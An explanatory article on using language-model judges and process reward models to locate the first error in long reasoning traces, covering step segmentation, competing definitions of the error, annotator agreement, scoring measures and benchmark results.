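# Automated Error Localisation in Long Reasoning Traces: LLM Judges, Memory Compression and Tool Checks

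## Reasoning traces, judges and the search for the first error

Automated error localisation uses a language model to find where a *reasoning trace* goes wrong. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The model that inspects the trace, called the *judge*, can be a different model from the writer or a fresh run of the same one. A program first splits the trace into numbered *steps*. The judge must then name the *first error*, which is the earliest step that commits to something false, or report that there is none.

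### Why traces are long

Language models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives the length of a token for its Claude models as roughly 3.5 English characters. A model produces tokens one after another, each based on the text before it, so it can use an intermediate result it has written down when producing later tokens.

Developers train reasoning models to work at length before they answer, and the traces these models write contain much more than results. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped the structure of 1,260 traces from five models and found plans, assumptions, restatements and abandoned approaches among the deductions. The reasoning models in the sample checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and reviewed the whole solution about six times. One of them, QwQ-32B, averaged 456 pieces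 per trace, most of them about a sentence long, on problems from the American mathematics competition AIME.

All this checking and backtracking uses many tokens. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) reports a case in which the model Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a correct 12-line program of 103 tokens. Harder tasks produce far longer traces. In *OEIS-Equiv*, Lin and Chen (2026) gave three reasoning models 200 tasks each, asking them to prove in the proof-checking language Lean that two short programs always produce the same output. Median output length ranged from 60,800 to 114,000 tokens, and at 3.5 characters per token the upper figure is about the length of a novel. The three models produced five proofs in 600 attempts. Lean rejects a bad proof automatically, but it checks only the finished proof, so someone still has to find where in the preceding reasoning the model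 misread a program.

A judge's *context window* limits how much of a trace it can read at once. The window covers all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a maximum of one million tokens for several of the company's 2026 models, so even the longest of these traces would fit, along with the judge's own reasoning. According to the same document, however, accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot.

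### How one error spreads

Suppose a shop charges 4 euros for a notebook and takes a quarter off the price of any order of more than ten. Mia orders twelve, pays 5 euros for delivery and hands over 50 euros. How much change does she get? A model writes:

1. Twelve notebooks at 4 euros cost 48 euros.
2. Twelve is more than ten, so the discount applies.
3. A quarter of 48 is 14, so the discount is 14 euros.
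4. The notebooks therefore cost 48 − 14 = 34 euros.
5. With delivery, the bill is 34 + 5 = 39 euros.
6. The change from 50 euros is 11 euros.

A quarter of 48 is 12, so the bill should be 41 euros and the change 9. The first error is at step 3. Steps 4 to 6 give false amounts, but the arithmetic in each is right, so a judge that checked step 5 and took the 34 as given would find no error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, treat this as the central problem, because later steps stay consistent with a wrong starting point and the first visible contradiction can come well after its source. If a seventh step calculated three quarters of 48 as 36, the contradiction with 34 would appear at step 7, but the mistake would still be at step 3.

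Whether steps 4 to 6 are themselves "wrong" is a matter of taste, which is why the usual form of the task leaves them out. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems with error labels from human experts, set it as follows. Given a problem $P$ and a solution divided into steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$, return the index of the earliest step that contains an error, or "none". (They count from 0 and write −1 for "none".) If $v_i = 1$ means that step $s_i$ is correct given $P$ and the steps before it, and $v_i = 0$ that it is not, the right answer is

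$$i^* = \min\{\, i : v_i = 0 \,\},$$

and "none" if no $v_i$ is 0. Other conventions exist: the instructions to judges in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a later mathematics benchmark, count every step that rests on an earlier error as wrong too, which would condemn steps 3 to 6 together.

Checking the final answer is much simpler, since it only requires comparing 11 with 9. But someone has to know that the correct answer is 9, and outside benchmarks often nobody does. The check also misses wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer. If the model had also misread the delivery charge at step 5 as 7 euros, its two mistakes would have cancelled out, giving a bill of 41 euros and the correct change of 9. Such cases are common in hard mathematics. Among the ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to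 problems from Omni-MATH, the most difficult of the four sources. The solutions came from open models of 2024, and the rates may well be lower for current models, but the rate rose with difficulty for every model that wrote the solutions.

*Detection* means saying whether a trace contains an error at all. *Exact localisation* means naming the step that the reference label marks as the error. A judge can detect an error but mislocate it, as one that blamed step 5 of the notebook trace would have done. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure. A judge may accept every step of a flawed solution, reject a flawed solution but point to the wrong step, or reject a correct step in a sound solution, which is a *false alarm*. The gap between detection and localisation widens with length, since a random guess about whether there is an error is right half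 the time, while localisation in a trace of 456 steps has 457 possible answers (any one of the steps, or no error).

Long traces add another difficulty because a reasoning model may correct its own errors. If the model had followed step 3 with "no, a quarter of 48 is 12" and continued from there, the first error would have been harmless. Lee and colleagues found that in reasoning models most erroneous steps play no part in deriving the final answer. To explain a failure, it is therefore often more useful to look for the *decisive error*, the earliest error that is never corrected and causes the failure.

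### Two kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a general-purpose language model used without special training. Its prompt contains the problem, the numbered steps and an instruction to find the first mistake, and the model replies with a step number and usually an explanation.

The alternative is a *process reward model*, or PRM, a model trained to score each step of a trace. (An outcome reward model, by contrast, scores only the final answer.) In the basic version that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe, the score of step $t$ is

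$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ are the steps up to and including step $t$, $f_\theta$ is the network, and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range between 0 and 1. Training uses steps with known labels, $y_t = 1$ for correct and $y_t = 0$ for wrong, and adjusts the network to make $-y_t \log r_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)$ small on average. That quantity grows steeply when the network is confident and mistaken. Turning scores into a location then takes only a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error, and the whole solution as correct if no step does. Scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.21, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.30 for the notebook trace would give step 3.

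The labels may come from people, which is expensive, or from an automatic procedure. One early PRM, Math-Shepherd, labelled each step by estimating how often it led to the correct final answer. A step can lead to the correct answer without being correct itself, as in the notebook trace, where two mistakes cancel out.

Prompted judges and PRMs differ less than they used to. A *generative* PRM writes a critique of each step before scoring it, and the score is often the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" rather than "no".

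### From finding errors to a standard test

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, May 2023) compared feedback on every step with feedback on the final result alone. Step-level feedback produced more reliable models. The OpenAI team also released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels on individual steps that many later PRMs were trained on.

In November 2023, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues investigated why models were so bad at correcting their own reasoning. Their paper, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, separated finding a mistake from fixing it. They chose five tasks in which mistakes would be unambiguous, such as sorting words alphabetically and multi-step arithmetic, and collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written on them. People without expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. On the same task, GPT-4,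 the best of five models, gave the right answer in 52.87% of cases.

In the second half of the experiment, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was. They kept the steps before the mistake, had the model rewrite the faulty step until it came out different, and let it finish from there. Depending on the task, this corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a randomly chosen step. However, up to 11% of the initially right answers became wrong. By simulating locators of varying quality, they estimated that the method needed the location to be correct about 60% to 70% of the time, which no model they tested achieved overall. They concluded that finding the mistake was the bottleneck.

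ProcessBench followed in December 2024 and made the search for the first error a standard test. Its problems were harder, its solutions came from twelve different models, and its answer format worked for both PRMs and prompted judges, so the two could be compared directly. The prompted judges outperformed the existing PRMs. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) also gave judges the reference solution, and they still had trouble locating the error.

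### What the location is good for

The most direct use of error localisation is still to guide repair. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Jury* that repair benefits from more than the location of an error. They had one model write 1,920 solutions to AIME problems, and a panel of judges flagged defects in 877 of them. When the same model retried those 877 with only the locations of the defects, it reached 71.2% accuracy. With a diagnosis of each defect and its severity, it reached 76.2%.

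Localisation also matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of all attempts at the same problem, and training uses this one value to make every step in the attempt more or less likely. A mistake at step fifty can therefore make the forty-nine good steps before it less likely too. If every attempt fails, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called *credit assignment*.

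In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) have a model compare its failed trace with a human-written solution, identify the first wrong step and write a replacement for that step alone. In the failed traces they examined, more than 60% of first errors came after step 50. On 334 problems that a small model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, continuing from the replacement step succeeded 1.56% of the time, compared with 0.07% when continuing from the original wrong step. Training on these corrections, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, raised accuracy on a set of Olympiad-level problems by nearly 14%.

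One row of their results appears to conflict with the 2023 finding. When the model retried from just before the error, which is essentially what PaLM 2 had done, its success rate stayed at 0.07%. When it proposed corrections without the human solution to compare against, the rate reached only 0.17%. PaLM 2, however, had been making slips on tasks it was able to do. When a problem is too hard for the model, knowing where the error is seems to help very little, and the benefit seems to come from having a correct step to replace the wrong one.

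A third use is cleaning training data. Developers train reasoning models on traces from other models, and a judge that can locate an error lets them discard the trace or rewrite only the faulty part.

Another reason to locate errors is oversight. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench because people need some way to supervise AI work that is too long or too difficult for them to check. Their labelling shows how soon checking becomes difficult. The annotators had doctoral-level mathematics, but they were hesitant enough on the harder problems that the organisers gave them the reference solutions. Even then, the organisers discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed on them, although the solutions averaged fewer than ten steps.

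### The working parts

A system for localising errors first divides the trace into numbered steps, so that each verdict can refer to a specific step. The division is obvious in the notebook example, but dividing a hundred thousand tokens full of revisions is a separate problem. The judge then examines the steps. Checking step 3 requires the order total of 48 euros, and in a long trace the relevant fact may be hundreds of steps back. Some systems therefore keep a *judge's memory*, a shortened record of earlier steps that the judge reads in place of the full text. For the notebooks, it might contain only "order: 48 euros; discount applies".

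When the judge is unsure about a step, a *tool check* can test it with something outside the judge, such as running code, a proof checker or a search. For example, one line of code can calculate a quarter of 48. Finally, the system reports at least the number of the first wrong step, such as 3, or the word "none". For each defect, the panel in *Reasoning Jury* returns the steps concerned, what went wrong, how serious it is, and a quotation from the trace as evidence, so that a person can check the verdict without reading the whole trace.

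## Dividing a trace into steps and deciding which error counts

An LLM judge gives its verdict as a step number, so the verdict depends on where the steps begin and end. It also depends on which error the judge is told to find, because a long trace usually contains several. Developers decide both before running the judge.

### Where to cut

*TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping models early to reduce cost, lists the methods used to divide a trace and finds no agreed definition of a step. A single token is too small to be right or wrong, and a single sentence often contains only part of a mathematical move. The most common method is to split the trace at every blank line, since reasoning models tend to leave one between thoughts. This takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same trace.

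*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tested whether blank lines mark changes of thought. For 200 blank lines from each of two collections of traces, three language models voted on whether the text after the line continued the thought before it. The thought changed at 33.5% of the blank lines in one collection and 28.0% in the other. Between the beginning and end of a single paragraph, it changed only 2.5% and 1.0% of the time. A paragraph therefore rarely mixes two thoughts, but about two in three blank lines fall in the middle of one. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), 73.2% of the paragraphs in a sample of 100 traces contained a single kind of mental activity. Splitting the traces into sentences instead raised the share to 89.0%, but it also raised the average number of pieces per trace from 112 to 182.

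A step is hard to judge when it contains only part of a thought. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a trace in which "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" is one step and the equation it introduces is the next. The first step makes no claim that could be false, and the second lacks the words that explain what the equation is for. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang and colleagues) points out that splitting at blank lines can also break up a piece of code, a multi-line algebraic derivation or a simple list of cases. If a model separates its thoughts with single line breaks, a program that splits at blank lines cannot separate them. Zheng and colleagues met both problems when they built ProcessBench. Some solutions were split into fragments, while others had several steps of reasoning in one long paragraph.

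In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues split a trace only where a blank line follows a full stop, an exclamation mark or a question mark. Lines of algebra and code rarely end with these marks, so they stay together, and a phrase such as "we have:" stays with its equation. Lee and colleagues begin with a similar rule, but also require the next paragraph to start with a capital letter. Such rules can leave steps too long. A long derivation without a full stop becomes a single step, and a trace without blank lines isn't divided at all.

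Another kind of rule looks for phrases that a model often uses to start a new thought, such as "Now". *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared this method with a segmentation by GPT-5 Mini on 545 traces from one model. The two matched on 91.5% of the pieces, and nearly all the other pieces were too long. But each model needs its own list because models use different phrases, and the comparison did not include programming tasks.

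A language model can divide a trace by meaning, which punctuation rules cannot do. But it has to copy out the trace to insert the boundaries, and it may change the text as it copies. Wang and colleagues rejected this method because the text came back altered and the boundaries moved from one run to the next. Lee and colleagues also found altered text, and some of their segments were longer than 10,000 characters. Even on the short solutions in ProcessBench, the segmenting model changed the content in just under 0.5% of cases. Such rare changes can still matter, because a model that copied "a quarter of 48 is 14" as "a quarter of 48 is 12" would remove the error that the judge is supposed to find.

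Several methods guard against this. The segmentation prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original exactly, which a program can easily check. Lee and colleagues let a language model subdivide only chunks that their rule has already cut, then match the pieces to the original text with an alignment algorithm. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, avoid most of the copying. For their benchmark, DeltaBench, a program first cut each trace at blank lines, and GPT-4 then named the first and last step of each *section*, a group of steps that deals with one sub-task. They divided any section of more than 50 steps again. The traces averaged 16 sections each, which people could label far more easily than a long run of tiny steps. Because a section gives only a rough location,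 the annotators also recorded the first wrong step inside each faulty one.

The last option is to have the solver mark its own steps. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked three frontier models to answer physics questions in numbered steps with one logical operation in each. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, favour this approach because boundaries that the model chooses as it writes give self-contained thoughts, while boundaries imposed afterwards may cut a thought short. Xiong and colleagues trained the solver to mark its steps. They first used a language model to divide existing traces under written rules, which required each step to serve one purpose and a new step to begin when the work entered a new phase, such as going from solving an equation to checking the answer. After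 training on these examples, the solver produced fewer, more complete steps and solved problems as well as before.

But a developer has to arrange this before the solver starts, so it can't be used on traces that already exist. Numbered working may also be much tidier than a model's free reasoning. The flawed physics solutions had a median length of about 10 to 12 steps, while QwQ-32B's competition traces had hundreds of pieces.

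### One trace, several answers

Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. The correct answer is 33. A model writes:

1. The pattern of such numbers repeats every 10, so I could count one block of 10 and multiply.
2. Counting the multiples separately is simpler, so I will do that instead.
3. There are 100 ÷ 4 = 25 multiples of 4.
4. 100 ÷ 6 is about 16.7, so there are 17 multiples of 6.
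5. Wait, 17 × 6 = 102, which is too big. There are 16.
6. The numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are the multiples of 24.
7. There are 4 of those up to 100, so I have counted 4 numbers twice.
8. The total is 25 + 16 − 4 = 37.
9. As a check, for 1 to 12 this method gives 3 + 2 − 0 = 5, but I can only list 4, 6, 8 and 12. I must have missed one.
10. The answer is 37.

The *first false step* is step 1, because the pattern repeats every 12 numbers. The error counts even though the model dropped the idea at once. Yeadon and colleagues define the first error as the earliest step in which the model commits to a false claim about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or its own earlier reasoning in the trace. Under their rules, a model can propose, test and abandon an approach without making an error, but a false claim it makes along the way still counts. If step 1 had said 12, the abandoned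 branch would not have counted as an error.

The word "commits" also means that assumptions a model makes for the sake of argument don't count as errors. In a proof by contradiction, the writer assumes a statement in order to refute it, and in a search through cases, the writer assumes several incompatible statements in turn. Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction and 2,514 of search through cases in their 1,260 traces. A judge that flagged every false assumption would raise many false alarms.

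Even this simple target can be judged by different standards. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim as an error merely because its justification is incomplete, whereas Zheng and colleagues list missing justifications among the errors that ProcessBench annotators should mark. A judge that correctly applies one set of instructions could therefore lose points on the other benchmark.

If the target is *all false steps*, the answer includes at least steps 1, 4 and 6. Steps 7 to 10 are debatable, like the later steps of the notebook trace. Lee and colleagues deal with this by labelling each step as correct, a *direct error* (wrong although its premises are right) or a *propagated error* (follows correctly from something wrong). Step 6 is then a direct error, and the steps that depend on it are propagated errors. DeltaBench requires judges to find every faulty section, which is useful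 for studying all of a model's weaknesses or cleaning up a trace.

*InT*, the method that repairs a trace by replacing one step, needs a different target. Replacing step 1 would achieve nothing, because the final answer does not depend on it. Yang and colleagues therefore ask the judge for the first *critical error*, which must pass two checks:

- It is a factual error or a logical fallacy that disrupts the current line of reasoning.
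- The trace never recovers from it. The judge has to look ahead and make sure that no later step corrects or disputes it.

Step 4 fails the second check because step 5 corrects it. Step 6 passes both checks. Step 1 is harder to classify because the model moves on without correcting or disputing it. A judge that reads the second check literally could stop at step 1, while one that treats abandoning a branch as recovery would continue to step 6. The instructions don't specify which reading is correct, although step 6 clearly fits the method's purpose better.

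The *decisive error* is step 6 on any reading, since the definition requires the error to cause the failure. If step 6 said 12 instead of 24, step 7 would find 8 numbers counted twice, and the total would be 33. But establishing the cause takes more work than finding a false statement, and people may disagree about it. Yeadon and colleagues label the first false step, partly to avoid having to judge the cause. In an example they gave their annotators, step 2 of a solution misstates the height from which a body falls, while an unrelated mistake at step 7 determines the numerical answer. They label step 2 as the error, although step 7 is the decisive one.

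Step 9 is one more candidate, because the method gives five numbers there and the list has four. A judge that scans for inconsistencies will flag this contradiction first, and it may accept the model's explanation that the list is incomplete. As in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, the contradiction is only a symptom, and the judge still has to work back from step 9 to find that the method was wrong and the list was right.

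In real traces the origin can also be spread over several steps, and a single step number then describes it only crudely. Yang and colleagues print a judge's report on a failed attempt at a problem about infinite sequences of integers that never settle into a repeating pattern. The error is the claim that such a sequence must contain infinitely many different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms. The judge places this mistaken idea at steps 10 to 14 and quotes it again from steps 25 to 34, and the argument built on it runs to step 142.

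### Following the premises

To tell whether an error matters, a judge has to know how later steps use it. Lee and colleagues record this in ReasoningFlow. A language model divides the trace into pieces of about a sentence, and splits a sentence that has two roles. For example, it splits "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a calculation and a plan. The model then gives each piece one of eight roles, such as reasoning, planning, assumption or reflection. Finally, it goes through the pieces one at a time and links each to the smallest set of earlier pieces needed to judge it. It labels every link with one of 14 relations, such as inference, verification or contradiction.

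The result is a *directed acyclic graph*, a network of links that only run forward. In the trace about multiples, the final answer depends on the total in step 8, which depends on steps 3, 5 and 7, and step 7 depends on step 6. No chain of inference leads from step 1 to the answer. Step 4 is linked to step 5 by contradiction rather than inference.

The roles are useful in themselves because a plan or an expression of doubt cannot be false. When Lee and colleagues ran existing process reward models on these traces, 24% to 51% of the errors the models reported were in plans and reflections.

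With the graph in place, a judge checked each reasoning piece against the earlier pieces linked to it. Lee and colleagues then sorted the errors in the reasoning models' traces by what became of them:

| What happened to the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Unused: it does not connect to the final answer | 79.6% |
| Neglected: it connects to a final answer that is correct | 6.0% |
| Faithful: it connects to a final answer that is wrong | 14.4% |

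Steps 1 and 4 above are unused errors, and step 6 is a faithful one. The two mistakes that cancelled out in the notebook trace would be neglected errors. So only about one error in seven led to a wrong answer.

The exact percentages warrant some caution. The unused share ranged from 63.9% for GPT-oss to 89.3% for DeepSeek-R1, both on the AIME problems. A language model also judged what counted as an error. When the researchers checked 153 of these errors by hand, 61.4% were clearly errors, 19.0% were errors to some extent and 19.6% were not errors.

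Two further checks supported the main finding. In a sample of 30 unused errors, only 10% seemed unused because the graph lacked a link. In most of the others, the model had changed strategy or corrected itself. A second annotating model, GPT-5.1, gave almost the same unused share for DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, 89.7%, but it divided the remaining errors very differently. The neglected share rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the faithful share fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. Automatic premise tracking seems fairly dependable for identifying irrelevant errors, but much less so for identifying errors that caused the failure.

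The physics solutions show a similar pattern. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 traces that contained an error but reached the correct answer. In eight of them the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it, in seven it concerned a side remark, and in seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the requested result. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two. Errors were thus harmless for several different reasons, though one would expect most errors to be harmless in traces that end correctly.

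A model's own signs of doubt give a judge only a rough guide to which errors the model has repaired. In ReasoningFlow, 45.6% of the steps that a reasoning model later criticised were correct. Explicit corrections were better evidence, since they raised the share of correct statements from 64% to 84%. Even so, most of the statements the models "corrected" were already right, and about one replacement in six was wrong. When a later step disputes an earlier one, as in the second check of *InT*, the judge still has to work out which is right.

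### How far people agree

Human labels are the standard for measuring judges, so disagreement among annotators limits what a judge's score can mean. On the simple tasks that Tyen and colleagues chose in 2023, annotators agreed almost perfectly on the first mistake. Yeadon and colleagues found less agreement on harder material. In their pilot, six annotators labelled the same 18 physics traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 85.9% on whether the trace contained an error, and 43.4% on the exact step of the first error. Allowing a difference of one step raised the last figure to 64.3%. The main source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning, and discussing it led to the rule about abandoned approaches.

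The main study had two independent sets of labels, one from physicists and one from AI models. The physicists annotated 174 of the 237 traces. For the AI set, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled every trace, GPT-5.5 challenged its verdicts and supplied its own labels, and Claude then gave a final verdict. The two sets agreed on whether there was an error in 79.3% of the traces that both covered. Where both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. These solutions were short and had numbered steps, and agreement may well be lower on raw traces with hundreds of steps.

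A rough calculation shows what such figures imply for a judge. Suppose that every trace has one right answer and that each annotator finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. If annotators who miss it rarely choose the same wrong step, two of them will agree with a probability of about $p^2$. Agreement of 43.4% then gives

$$p \approx \sqrt{0.434} \approx 0.66.$$

A perfect judge would therefore score about 66% against one annotator's labels, and a judge as accurate as the annotators would score about 43%. If the two arms of the main study were equally reliable, the same calculation would give a ceiling of 72%.

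Some traces may have more than one right answer. Yeadon and colleagues report that two neighbouring steps were often both defensible choices. If annotators choose between two such steps at random, no judge, however good, can be expected to agree with more than half of their labels on those traces.

Benchmark builders try to raise the ceiling by improving the labels. In the physics study, the lead author settled disagreements between the two arms without knowing which arm had proposed each label. This made the standard consistent, but the labels for 16 of the 24 traces with a correct answer and a hidden error rest on that one person's decision. Zheng and colleagues instead kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed. Even among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators were unanimous on only 66.7% of the flawed grade-school solutions and 47.8% of the flawed solutions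 to Omni-MATH problems. For sound solutions the figures were 95.9% and 80.1%, so people agreed more often that a solution had no error than on where an error was. Discarding disputed solutions makes the scores easier to interpret but also removes ambiguous cases of the kind a judge will meet in practice.

Judges also often miss the error when its location is not in dispute. The eight judges in the physics study, working without the correct answer, named the labelled step in 26.1% of the flawed traces on average. On the 19 traces where both arms and the final label agreed on the step, the average was still only 38.2%, even though those traces were probably easier as well as less ambiguous.

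## How localisation is scored, and how well judges do on written reasoning

GPT-5.4, a frontier model from March 2026, scores 84 out of 100 as a judge on one benchmark and 47 on another. The gap comes partly from differences in the traces and partly from the scoring. Some benchmarks give credit only for identifying the first error, while others score every step or section.

### The measures

Suppose two judges read the same six traces of five steps each. The first is careful but makes mistakes, and the second marks every step as wrong.

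| Trace | Wrong steps | Careful judge marks | Second judge marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 1 to 5 |
| B | 2, 5 | 3, 5 | 1 to 5 |
| C | 4 | none | 1 to 5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 to 5 |
| E | none | none | 1 to 5 |
| F | none | none | 1 to 5 |

The lowest-numbered step that a judge marks is its answer for the first error.

For detection, *recall* is the share of flawed traces that a judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound traces that it passes. The careful judge flags three of the four flawed traces and passes both sound ones. The second judge flags all six traces, so its recall is perfect but its specificity is zero. Yeadon and colleagues use *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and specificity. The careful judge scores 87.5% and the second scores 50%, which is the expected score for random guessing.

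Exact localisation is stricter:

$$L = \frac{\text{flawed traces in which the judge names the first error}}{\text{all flawed traces}}.$$

Missing the error and naming the wrong step both count as failures. The careful judge succeeds on A and D, so $L$ is 50%. *Localisation within one step* also counts answers that are one step off, which adds trace B and raises the figure to 75%.

Guessing works fairly well on traces this short. A judge that picked one of the five steps at random would be exactly right 20% of the time, and within one step of the error 55% of the time on these four traces. A *chance-corrected score* allows for this:

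$$\frac{L - L_{\text{chance}}}{1 - L_{\text{chance}}}.$$

The chance-corrected score is 0 for a judge that does no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The careful judge gets (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.38. The same formula gives 0.43 for the agreement between the two sets of labels in the physics study. The correction is only rough if it assumes that every step is equally likely to contain the first error. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found a large share of first errors within the first four to six steps, so a judge could beat uniform guessing without reading the trace by always naming an early step where first errors are common.

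The *ProcessBench F1* combines exact localisation with accuracy on sound traces. If $A_{\text{err}}$ is the share of flawed traces in which the judge names the right step, and $A_{\text{ok}}$ is the share of sound traces for which it answers "none", then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_{\text{err}}\,A_{\text{ok}}}{A_{\text{err}} + A_{\text{ok}}}.$$

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two numbers and is zero if either is zero. The careful judge has 50% and 100%, so its harmonic mean is 67%.

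*Step-level balanced F1* applies the same formula to individual steps. It is the harmonic mean of error recall (the share of wrong steps that the judge marks) and specificity (the share of correct steps that it leaves unmarked). The careful judge marks four of the six wrong steps and leaves 23 of the 24 correct steps unmarked, so it scores 79%.

In most other fields, F1 means the harmonic mean of recall and *precision*, the share of marked items that are really wrong. DeltaBench uses this version on the sections of a trace. With precision $P_j$ and recall $R_j$ on trace $j$, the *section-level macro-F1* over $N$ traces is

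$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{2\,P_j R_j}{P_j + R_j}.$$

"Macro" means every trace has equal weight, however many sections it contains. If each step above counts as a section, the careful judge scores 1, 0.5, 0 and 1 on the four flawed traces, an average of 63%.

| Measure | Careful judge | Judge that marks everything |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, by trace | 75% | 100% |
| Error recall, by step | 67% | 100% |
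| Exact localisation | 50% | 25% |
| Localisation within one step | 75% | 50% |
| Chance-corrected exact localisation | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| ProcessBench F1 | 67% | 0% |
| Step-level balanced F1 | 79% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 on flawed traces | 63% | 45% |

The judge that marks everything as an error still scores 45% on macro-F1, because macro-F1 does not include specificity. Balanced accuracy has a similar weakness, since a judge that accepts everything scores 50%. Both judges score zero on the two balanced F1 measures.

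### Short solutions, where little room is left

The solutions in ProcessBench are short, averaging about five steps for the grade-school problems of GSM8K and eight or nine for the olympiad problems of OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues report average lengths from 264 tokens for the easiest set to about 760 for the hardest. Of the 3,400 solutions, 400 are for GSM8K problems, and 1,000 each are for OlympiadBench, Omni-MATH and the competition problems of MATH.

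In 2024, GPT-4o averaged an F1 of 61.9 over the four subsets, scoring 79.2 on GSM8K but only 53.5 on Omni-MATH. The early reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9 and stayed above 82 on every subset. The best existing PRM averaged only 42.1, but Zheng and colleagues trained one on the human labels of PRM800K that averaged 56.5. The weaker prompted judges mostly failed by accepting flawed reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, for instance, passed 97.3% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions but located the error in only 19.5% of the flawed ones.

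A validation from October 2026 suggests that the easier half of ProcessBench, drawn from GSM8K and MATH, leaves little room to measure further improvement in judges. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, needed a judge to find the first error in thousands of solutions by small models, and tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a sample of 200 solutions from this half, 100 of them flawed. The model named the exact step in 85 of the flawed solutions and came within one step in 94, so it detected errors in at least 94. It passed 97 of the 100 sound solutions.

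The judge saw a reference solution and the correct answer, yet its F1 was 90.6, close to the 91.1 that o1-mini averaged on the same two subsets in 2024 without any reference. The sample is too small for a fine comparison, but a much newer model with a reference solution should have scored clearly higher if there had been much room for improvement. Disputed labels may account for many of the remaining misses. The first three annotators were unanimous on only 59.4% of the flawed MATH solutions, and nine of the judge's 15 misses were off by a single step. Theron labelled 30 of the small models' flawed solutions by hand, without seeing the judge's answers, and chose the same step as the judge in 28.

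The small models' stated confidence was little help in finding their errors. Theron had four of these models, with 7 to 15 billion parameters, state their confidence after every step. Their average confidence in the first wrong step ranged from 95.3% to 99.9%. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a trace, confidence distinguished wrong steps from right ones at close to chance level.

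Trained PRMs have improved, but they remain behind the best prompted judge of 2024. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 75.8 on ProcessBench for a 14-billion-parameter PRM that also reads the steps after the one it is judging. That is well above GPT-4o but 12 points below o1-mini. The harder half of ProcessBench may therefore still distinguish stronger judges from weaker ones. On Omni-MATH, even o1-mini located the error in only 74.8% of the flawed solutions.

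### Long traces, where scores have risen slowly

DeltaBench, whose traces He and colleagues divided into sections, has 1,236 traces from three early reasoning models: QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces are the models' unedited working. They average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246. Mathematics accounts for 562 of them, programming for 373, and the natural sciences and general reasoning for the rest. Before human annotation, He and colleagues used automatic checks to select traces that probably contained errors.

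The judge has to find all the faulty sections. GPT-4-turbo had the best macro-F1 in early 2025, at 40.8. Surprisingly, GPT-4o-mini scored 37.8 and beat the larger GPT-4o, at 30.9, while o1-mini, which excelled on ProcessBench, scored only 19.9. The four leading judges had similar precision, between 32% and 37%, but their recall ranged from 37% to 57%. Their ranking therefore seems to depend largely on how readily they flagged sections, which macro-F1 penalises only mildly.

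He and colleagues also sorted the results by kind of error. Most judges were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% for calculation and 23% for strategy. A judge can spot a wrong product in a single line, but may need to know a better plan to recognise a bad one.

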